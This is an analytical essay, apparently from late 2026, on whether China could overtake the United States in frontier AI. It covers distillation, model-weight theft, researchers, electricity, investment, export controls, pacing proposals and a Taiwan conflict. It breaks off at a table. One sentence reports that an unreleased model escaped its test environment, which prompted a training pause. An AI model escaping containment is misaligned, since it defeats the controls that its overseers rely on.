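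Reinforcement learning can take a student model beyond its teacher, because a program can check a proof or a piece of code even if no teacher has produced it. Distillation gives the student a good starting point, since a model learns little from problems it never solves. From there, however, the follower is doing the same work as the leader with fewer chips. Guo and colleagues similarly concluded from their own results that distillation is economical, but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

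Distillers also have to wait for access to the models they copy. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public could use a model of that class, Fable 5. Distillers can react quickly once a model is on sale. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If American companies keep their best models private for longer, distillers will have to wait longer to copy them.

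Copying also helps less as the follower catches up. A developer nine months behind can learn a lot from the leading model's answers. Once it draws level, it has no generally stronger model to learn from, though it could still copy particular skills from rivals that are better in some areas. A general lead would have to come from its own research and chips.

Some analysts see signs of this dependence in Kimi K3's results, which were much weaker in hacking than in general coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned mainly from Claude's answers on ordinary subjects. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little of that material. The American models were tested with those safeguards off, so their scores reflect skills that a distiller could not easily have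 copied.

The explanation is reasonable but far from proven. K3 was also far behind on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and Anthropic has no comparable reason to block mathematics. Chinese models have trailed American ones in hacking since at least early 2025, according to CAISI's data. Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking, or K3 may be weaker at all very difficult tasks.

### Stealing the model itself

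Stealing a model's weights would give China all of the model's capabilities, including those that safeguards block customers from using. China could remove those safeguards, read the model's full reasoning and use it to train other models without limit. If the model was unreleased, China would also not have to wait for its launch.

Even with the weights of an American model, China would need chips to run it. A model as large as Kimi K3, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 1.4 TB, so ten of Huawei's 144 GB Ascend 950DTs could hold one copy. Serving millions of users or running thousands of automated AI researchers would take far more chips. The weights also would not be enough to work out how to train the next model. Training code, data and experimental results would help more with that, so these trade secrets could be worth more than weights in the long run.

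Theft of weights would bring China level at best, because the American company would still have the same model. By the simple model of research used earlier, a thief with equal labour and a tenth of the research compute would then progress at 35 per cent of the victim's speed. If AI models did all the research, a tenth of the chips would also mean a tenth of the labour:

0.1^0.55 (labour) × 0.1^0.45 (compute) = 0.1

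The thief would progress at only 10 per cent of the victim's speed. If the victim gained seven points on the ECI in six months, the thief would gain 0.7 to 2.5 points and fall 4.5 to 6.3 points behind, unless it stole again.

China is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. In the best-documented case of related theft, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. While working with Chinese companies, Ding had copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. The New York Times reported that in 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum but did not reach the systems that held the company's models. OpenAI saw no link to a foreign government.

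The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, since a successful spy would try to leave no trace. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the think tank RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach that level, and that reaching it would require new research and help from the government.

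*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast, describes China stealing the weights of the best American model in early 2027. In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025. The theft removes most of the American lead, and Chinese researchers use the stolen model to speed up their own work. The American company still stays slightly ahead because it can run many more copies of its models and soon has a better one.

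## Does China have the researchers, the electricity and the money?

To take a general lead, a Chinese developer would have to rely on its own research, which requires researchers, electricity and money as well as chips. China probably has more top AI researchers than the United States now, and it builds power stations far faster. It has much less money to invest, but for now the shortage of chips limits what more money could buy.

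### Where top researchers study and work

The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It took a sample of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that rejects about three quarters of submissions, and looked up where the authors had studied and where they worked. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers, by almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference. The think tank Carnegie China has also compared 2022 with 2025, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The table takes MacroPolo's figures from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

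| Study | Year | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | nearly half | 28% | 42% |
| The Economist | 2025 | half | 37% | 32% |
| Carnegie China | 2022 | – | 27% | 46% |
| Carnegie China | 2025 | – | 41% | 34% |

Both newer studies put China ahead by five or six percentage points. The main reason is that fewer Chinese graduates leave. In 2019, about a third of the NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China had stayed there, compared with 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned home rose from 12 to 28 per cent between 2019 and 2025. The Economist calculates that if the trend continues, China will have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028.

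The American lead may have lasted longer among the very best AI researchers. In 2022, far more of the top 2 per cent or so still worked in the United States than in any other country, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a different dataset to track the net flow (arrivals minus departures) of authors and inventors between countries. The American figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, which would mean the yearly gain fell from about 3,900 people to about 310. The United States has about 220,000 such authors and inventors, so even the peak inflow added less than 2 per cent a year. The fall will matter a good deal if it lasts a decade, but it has hardly changed the size of the workforce so far.

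Fortune (2026) reported the trend as an 89 per cent drop since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States, but a fall in net flow can also come from more people leaving. Fortune also quotes the Stanford report's claim that the United States has the most AI researchers "of any country by far", but the dataset covers only people outside China. The data firm Digital Science, cited by The Economist, finds that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, though 47 per cent of them are students.

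### What the counts miss

Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need them for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little. Tsinghua University employed the most NeurIPS authors in 2025, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Peking and Tsinghua also lead Carnegie China's ranking of workplaces. Much of China's lead is therefore in universities, which do not train frontier models.

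The counts also give a student with one good paper the same weight as an engineer who has kept tens of thousands of chips working together for three months. That engineer knows which small experiments predict the results of a large run, how to find a failing chip before it does damage, and when to stop and go back to an earlier version of the model. Companies rarely publish this knowledge, and people mostly learn it by working on large runs. American developers have more chips to practise on. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says only about a dozen companies in China can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining.

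Building a frontier model doesn't take a huge team. The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, including people in marketing and design. China has enough good researchers for many teams of that size.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is the Chinese developer whose staff outsiders know most about, because its papers list so many of them. In April 2025, Johnston and Zegart, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 authors of its first five main papers. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that covers seven papers and 356 authors. It could establish the affiliations of 271 of them:

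- 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.
- 80 (30 per cent) had at some point had an American affiliation, and most of these are now in China.
- 31 people contributed to all seven papers, and ten of them had worked or studied only in China.

So DeepSeek could have recruited more than half of these authors even if no Chinese student had gone abroad. But experience abroad was more common in the core team than the company's reputation suggests. The Economist writes that none of the core contributors to R1 had a foreign degree. That is compatible with Hoover's figures, since someone can work or do research abroad without taking a degree there. The 80 authors with American experience are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

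The study found that 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is not a general rate of return, because researchers who settled in the United States were unlikely to appear on a DeepSeek paper. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. However, their sample leaves out younger researchers who never went to the United States.

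### Researchers on the move

A few returnees can make a large difference. One of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI. Returnees may also improve the work of local scientists. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, which covers all the sciences, links one extra returnee at a typical institution to a 17 per cent gain in the quality of nearby local scientists' work. Some of that gain may be because returnees choose places that are already improving.

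Few researchers leave American AI companies for China, but the number is rising, and they bring experience that conference counts don't measure. Headhunters told the Financial Times that they had helped more than 30 US-based AI researchers move to China in 12 months, up from a low single-digit number a year earlier, according to AI Directory. Yonglong Tian, formerly of OpenAI, now leads work at Tencent on models that handle images and sound as well as text (TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026)). In November, Chinese media reported that another OpenAI researcher, Wang Ruochen, had returned to China and might join Tian's team, though nobody had confirmed the move to Tencent (凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026)).

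American policy has encouraged some of these departures. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays and threats of a ban on Chinese students since 2018. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. More recently, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. This policy is risky for the United States because about 35 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at its institutions have a first degree from China, the same share as have one from the United States.

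China has meanwhile made it harder for its own researchers to leave. The controls began at DeepSeek and later spread to other private companies, where employers asked top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By May 2026, some leading staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). National rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*

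These limits will probably keep some knowledge in China, but they could discourage researchers abroad from returning. Academics who go back already face bureaucratic and political constraints, and some lose their international collaborators, a researcher told Skillen in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*.

Chinese companies also recruit heavily from one another. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior staff left the large internet companies in a year, and that pay for the most sought-after specialists reached 20 million yuan ($2.8 million). Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, the ByteDance unit that builds its main models, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Such moves spread know-how between companies, though they may slow ByteDance's progress somewhat.

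### How much is a larger workforce worth?

The simple model of research used earlier, in which progress depends on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a rough answer. China has about 1.19 times as many top researchers as the United States on Carnegie China's figures:

1.19^0.55 ≈ 1.10

With equal chips, China would progress 10 per cent faster. With twice as many researchers, it would progress 46 per cent faster. But a tenth of the research compute cuts the speed to about 35 per cent, so the two together give:

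1.46 × 0.35 ≈ 0.52

In the model, China would progress at about half the American speed even with twice as many researchers. The model treats all researchers as equally good and well organised, so a brilliant small team could progress faster than it predicts. It still suggests that China's shortage of chips slows it down much more than its present lead in researchers speeds it up.

Automated research would further reduce the value of a large workforce. If AI systems did nine times as much research as a developer's human staff, doubling the staff would raise total labour by only 10 per cent and the speed of progress by 5 per cent. The AI systems would need chips, which China lacks. People who are good at choosing what to work on might become more valuable, but a developer needs relatively few of them.

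### Electricity

China's advantage in power generation is much larger than its advantage in researchers. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to official statistics, compared with just under 50 in the United States. Most of the Chinese total was solar and wind, which produce far less than their rated capacity. If the new plants averaged a fifth of their capacity, they would still supply 86 gigawatts.

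The AI chips in China need only a small part of that. The 1.8 million H100 equivalents in the country at the end of 2025 would use 2.5 gigawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. If Chinese chips raised the average power per H100 equivalent to two and a half times that level, the total would be 6.3 gigawatts.

Data centres also need a connection to the grid. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the utility Dominion Energy said in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years for one. American developers have avoided some of the delay by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. Comparable Chinese figures are hard to find, but the government steers data centres towards provinces with plenty of power, such as Inner Mongolia. American data centres still use more electricity than those of any other country, followed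 by China's, according to International Energy Agency estimates in the Stanford report.

Cheap electricity partly makes up for inefficient chips. Suppose that a Chinese chip uses 2.5 times as much energy per operation as an American one, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents in China and 9 cents in the United States. One H100 equivalent running for a year then costs:

United States: 1.4 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $1,100

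China: 1.4 kW × 2.5 × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $1,530

At the American electricity price, the Chinese chip would cost about $2,760 a year to run, so China's cheaper power offsets roughly three quarters of the extra cost. China's electricity price would have to fall to 3.6 cents to offset all of it. But the remaining $430 a year is small compared with the price of the hardware, since the two Ascend 950DTs that make up one H100 equivalent cost about $74,500 at September's price.

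Spare electricity lets China run power-hungry hardware, including Huawei's very large systems, without much concern for the bill, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. If a developer has only 30,000 chips, a local grid that could power 300,000 doesn't let it train a larger model.

Power could still help China by holding back the United States. If the world adds 30 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 72 per cent of them go to the United States, American data centres will have to accommodate the equivalent of 8.6 million Nvidia B300s. At about 2 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling:

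8.6 million × 2 kW ≈ 17 GW

That is about a third of the generating capacity the United States added in 2024, and data centres need it day and night. A serious shortage is possible, but if power limited the United States to 10 gigawatts a year, the country could still run 5 million new B300s, or 12.5 million H100 equivalents. That is about ten times what all Chinese chip designers are likely to produce in 2026. An American power shortage could change who leads only if it lasted for years while Chinese chip production grew quickly.

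### Money

Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to the Stanford figures in Fortune. The ratio overstates the difference because databases of private investment record deals by venture capital firms and similar investors but omit China's guidance funds, through which national and local governments buy stakes in companies they want to promote. The Next Web (2026) makes the same objection.

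Stanford HAI cites an estimate that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly over 24 years, that is $7.7 billion a year:

$12.4 billion + $7.7 billion ≈ $20 billion

$285.9 billion ÷ $20 billion ≈ 14

Recent years were probably well above the average, so the true ratio may be lower than 14 to 1. But even if all $184 billion had arrived in 2025, China's total would have been $196 billion, well short of the US total. The US government adds comparatively little, with about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

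Private-investment figures also omit what large companies spend from their own revenue and borrowing. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That adds up to as much as $740 billion, most of it for data centres and chips. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, and Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years. On these figures, the two Chinese companies would together spend about $41 billion a year, roughly an eighteenth of the four American companies' total, though both may have raised their plans since.

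Stock markets give Chinese developers another source of money. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised roughly $600 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX had raised about $1.7 billion in Shanghai the month before. Listings also let early investors sell their shares and back new companies. But these sums are small by American standards, and American developers can list too. Anthropic completed a record listing in November, according to 凤凰网.

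State support matters more for chips than for models. The third round of China's national chip fund, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) for chip factories and their suppliers, none of which counts as private investment in AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. These discounts save operators little, as the calculation above shows, but they give Huawei and its Chinese competitors a more certain market.

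More money for AI developers would do less than the investment gap suggests. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026:

320,000 × $37,255 ≈ $12 billion

So Chinese AI companies could have bought the whole year's output with what private investors gave them in 2025. Doubling their budgets would mainly raise the price. Until November, they could spend extra money renting Nvidia chips abroad, but the new rule has blocked most of that. Money can still pay for more memory and chip factories in China, but these take at least a year to build and longer to reach good yields.

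## Under what conditions would China take the lead?

On current trends, China's best models will stay seven to nine months behind America's. To take the lead and keep it, a Chinese developer would need something to change. Very powerful AI could arrive later, AI research could be automated, American progress could slow, the export controls could change, or a conflict could break out over Taiwan.

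### If the most powerful AI arrives later

If AI surpasses top human experts in 2027 or 2028, companies will have built it mostly with chips that already exist or that TSMC is about to make. If that happens well after 2030, China could by then have its own EUV machines and plenty of high-bandwidth memory.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

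Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these methods rely on data about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's forecast also changed a lot in one autumn and could change back. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that the group now thinks has happened.

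In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil forecast slower progress. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

More time would not help China unless its chip production also grew faster than America's. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's output roughly doubles every year, reaching about 15 million H100e in 2030. But Epoch expects Nvidia's output to more than double every year, reaching about 100 million in 2028. If Nvidia kept up that pace until 2030, Huawei would be making 3 or 4 per cent as much as Nvidia, about the same as now.

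American growth could slow, since each doubling takes more factories, electricity and money. Suppose Nvidia's output grows by only 30 per cent a year after 2028, while Huawei's keeps doubling:

Nvidia in 2030: 100 million × 1.3² = 169 million H100e

Years after 2030 until Huawei catches up: ln(169 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.3) ≈ 5.6

Huawei would then match Nvidia's yearly output in about 2036. That is too late to matter if Lifland and colleagues are right, but it is four years before Erdil's median date. Early signs of this path would be Chinese mass production of high-bandwidth memory, a Chinese EUV machine that makes working chips by 2028, and falling capital spending at the large American companies.

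### If AI automates AI research

A company with better AI can use it to build the next model sooner, so a small lead could grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a seven-month lead is worth nearly two doublings:

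2^(7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.8

The leader's AI could complete tasks almost four times as long as the follower's, but it would not do research four times as fast because experiments still take time and chips.

AI progress has already begun to accelerate somewhat. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at 1.7-fold, which is consistent with 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

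Suppose the best American score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) now rises by 28 points a year, twice the old rate, while the best Chinese score rises by 14. In a year, the gap would grow from about 13 points to about 27. The backward-looking lag (the time since an American model first matched the best Chinese score) would grow only to about 12 months, because American models would have gained those points quickly. But Chinese developers would need another 23 months to reach the level American models had by then.

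If Chinese developers also doubled their pace, the gap would stay at 13 points, which they could cover in less than six months. They could learn the methods from published papers, people who change jobs, or spying. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

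A recipe is less useful without chips. Anthropic's June report on AI that builds AI describes a future in which computing power determines the pace of research more than human labour does, as Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, summarises it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives an idea of how much computing power researchers already use. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At the late November price of renting a B300, that would pay for about 35 H100e running around the clock:

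$7.19 ÷ 2.5 ≈ $2.88 per H100e-hour

$2,400 ÷ $2.88 ÷ 24 ≈ 35

A laboratory with 1,000 such researchers would need up to 35,000 H100e for their AI assistants, not counting experiments. The true number is lower, because list prices include OpenAI's margin. The 35,000 figure is about 2 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and a quarter of what each of ChinaTalk's 20 Chinese developers would have had if they had shared the country's chips equally.

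AI is still poor at judgement, which is the best reason to doubt that automation will soon decide the race. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

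OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. In October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. As long as people have to make the important choices, the American lead will compound more slowly, and China's many researchers will keep more of their value.

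If American ECI scores keep rising at twice the old rate in 2027 and Chinese scores do not, automation is probably widening the American lead. If both accelerate, the methods are probably spreading to China.

### If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not

Lifland and colleagues responded to their own forecast by calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown. The most detailed plan for a slowdown comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He published it on 30 November and wants legislation with five elements:

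- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of its training or internal use, even if they never released it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models and could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as bank examiners do.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
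- An agency would stop models that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on research. He now prefers capability thresholds, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The choice matters for the race because thresholds would let American companies keep adding chips during a slowdown and speed up again afterwards.

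Some companies have already slowed down a little. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI later disclosed a pause in September, which may be the same one. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and roughly tied the ECI record, so a company can evidently pause briefly without losing its position.

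The usual objection to a pause is that China would keep going and take the lead. Amodei accepts this objection to a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026) criticizes Amodei's views on China in *The Race to What?* but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He disagrees about the stakes, because he doubts that a small lead in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and other sources of national strength.

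Supporters of a slowdown, such as Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reply that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. The arithmetic supports this claim if the delays are short. If American companies had to wait twice a year, they would lose at most four to six months of progress annually, and a lead of seven to nine months would last between 14 and 27 months. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with their older models during each wait. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to distil.

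A long halt by American companies alone would let China take the lead. At 14 points a year, Chinese developers would close the present 13-point gap in about 11 months, which is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability.

A verified agreement with China would allow a longer slowdown. The September essay proposes international coordination as its third step, with the export controls kept in place. It acknowledges that checking Chinese compliance would be hard. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps in an emergency, but neither government can use it to check what the other is training. The chip shortage might make verification somewhat easier, since a country with few large clusters has fewer places to hide a frontier training run.

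Sceptics also doubt that American companies would slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American there was "zero chance", and that Elon Musk would never do it even if China were not a factor. Musk has since backed Amodei's September call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), though doing so is much easier than delaying a model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that the essay specifies no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

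The sign to watch for is therefore a binding American law or a series of long voluntary delays, with no Chinese equivalent. A law that delayed only releases could make China appear to lead even though American companies were still using stronger models internally.

### If the export controls change

Jensen Huang has long argued that export controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips and reduce Nvidia's influence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects more broadly to the idea behind the controls, that whoever reaches general AI first wins the whole contest.

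Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, and by May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share at 50 per cent, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has gained customers who find faults in its software and help to improve it. Developers that have rewritten their code for Huawei's chips also have less reason to return to Nvidia.

It is less clear whether the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. Blablová and Rahman note that a national plan from 2017, five years before the first AI chip rule, already identified hardware as a weakness. IFP predicted in 2025 that Beijing would create artificial demand for Chinese chips regardless of which chips Washington allowed China to buy. That prediction largely held in 2026, when Washington approved H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies but Beijing kept most of the chips out.

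People who argue that the controls work point to Chinese companies' dependence on foreign chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told senators that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. According to IFP, teardowns of Huawei's chips up to October 2025 had found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese buyers still pay smugglers well above the normal price for Nvidia chips, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei could meet their needs.

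Nvidia and Anthropic both have commercial interests here. The evidence favours the controls for the next few years, because Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips and memory to replace American ones. Huang's argument is stronger over 10 or 15 years. The growth in Chinese chipmaking that the controls encourage will come too late to matter if the most powerful AI arrives in 2027, but it could matter a great deal if that AI arrives in 2040.

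IFP estimated the effect of a large relaxation of export controls by modelling sales of Nvidia's B30A in 2026. The B30A would have half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. A buyer could match the power of a B300 training cluster by connecting twice as many B30As, and the cluster would cost only about 20 per cent more.

| Scenario for 2026 | Share of American AI chips going to China | American advantage in new computing power |
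|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 0% | 31× |
| Smuggling only | about 4% | 11–12× |
| Nvidia sells China as large a share as before the controls | 14–16% | 3.3–4× |
| China stockpiles Nvidia chips | 22–28% | 1.7–2.4× |
| All American chip companies sell heavily to China | 31–45% | 1.6× in America's favour to 1.1× in China's |

The ranges depend mainly on whether Nvidia and its suppliers could make extra chips for China or would have to take them from other customers. In the most extreme case they can't make any more, and 45 per cent of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that American companies produce go to China. The United States gets three quarters of the rest, and Chinese companies add 0.17 million of their own:

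China: 6.89 × 0.45 + 0.17 ≈ 3.27 million

United States: 6.89 × 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 2.84 million

These figures cover only one year's chips. If the United States had 72 per cent of the world's running AI chips at the start of 2026, even the extreme case would have left it with nearly twice China's total at the end of the year. A second year of such sales would have removed most of that advantage. IFP's 31-fold figure also looks too high, because Chinese production has grown faster than IFP assumed. With 1.2 million H100e from Chinese designers and about 21.6 million going to the United States, the US advantage without exports or smuggling would be about 18-fold.

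Congress is moving towards tighter controls. Seth reported that lawmakers were advancing bills in July to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking machines. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that by early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

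New restrictions on chipmaking machines would probably do more lasting damage to China than new restrictions on chips. In October 2025, most Chinese buyers could still get ASML's NXT:1980, an older DUV immersion machine that can make 7 nm chips. IFP recommended banning all such sales. A ban would stop most of SMIC's expansion, since China makes few immersion machines itself.

A relaxation of export controls large enough to affect the lead would be easy to see in Nvidia's accounts. Before the controls, China provided 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. The same share today would be about $30 billion a quarter, compared with the $2.4 billion China provided in the latest quarter. Beijing would also have to allow the imports, so American licences alone are a poor indicator of sales.

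### If a conflict cuts off Taiwan's chips

TSMC makes the vast majority of American-designed AI chips in Taiwan. According to IFP, virtually all of them also go through TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, which joins the logic dies to their memory. TSMC now makes wafers for some Blackwell chips in Arizona, but those wafers are useful only if there is enough packaging capacity outside Taiwan.

A war or blockade could stop most of the supply of new American AI chips within months, but American developers would keep the chips they already have. If the world has 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 72 per cent of them are in the United States, the United States would have about 36 million. China would have roughly 2.9 million, not counting those it rents.

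China would lose supplies too. TSMC also makes the Nvidia chips that China smuggles or rents, and foreign data centres would probably cut off Chinese customers. SMIC uses imported lithography machines, and the companies that supply their spare parts and maintenance would probably stop. If the fighting disrupted South Korean exports, both sides would run short of memory. One advantage for China is that SMIC makes Huawei's newest chips on the mainland. Its factories could keep running for a while if they escaped damage and had enough parts and materials in stock.

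A rough calculation shows how long it would take for this to change who has more computing power. Suppose a conflict begins in early 2027 and the United States receives no more AI chips. Suppose also that Chinese production doubles every year from 1.2 million H100e in 2026, undisturbed by the war. China's total at the end of 2030, in millions of H100e, would be:

2.9 + 2.4 + 4.8 + 9.6 + 19.2 ≈ 39

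Even on assumptions that strongly favour China, it would not pass the American stock of 36 million chips until the end of 2030. China could pass it sooner if many American chips wore out, but war and sanctions would more likely slow Chinese production. If AI surpasses human experts in 2027 or 2028, that would be too early for a conflict to give China more computing power than the United States.

The danger is greater in the 2030s. By then SMIC could be producing chips in volume with Chinese machines, and a United States that still relied on Taiwan would lose more than China. How quickly the balance shifts depends on how much advanced chip production and packaging TSMC and its competitors move out of Taiwan.

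The race could itself make a conflict more likely. In the *AI 2027* scenario, both countries move forces towards Taiwan after China steals an American model and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might be tempted to cut off its rival's chips, even if doing so greatly harmed its own country. The harm to China would extend far beyond AI, because it depends on seaborne trade and could lose much of it.

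### Combinations that could produce an overtaking

Of these changes, only a long American halt would be likely to put China ahead soon on its own, though several together could. The table shows how long Chinese developers would need to catch up at different rates of progress, assuming a gap of 13 ECI points. A Chinese pace of 18 points a year represents restored access to chips. In the simple research model used earlier, that acceleration would require about 1.75 times as much research compute.

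| Situation | American pace (points a year) | Chinese pace (points a year) | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only American research accelerates | 28 | 14 | Never |
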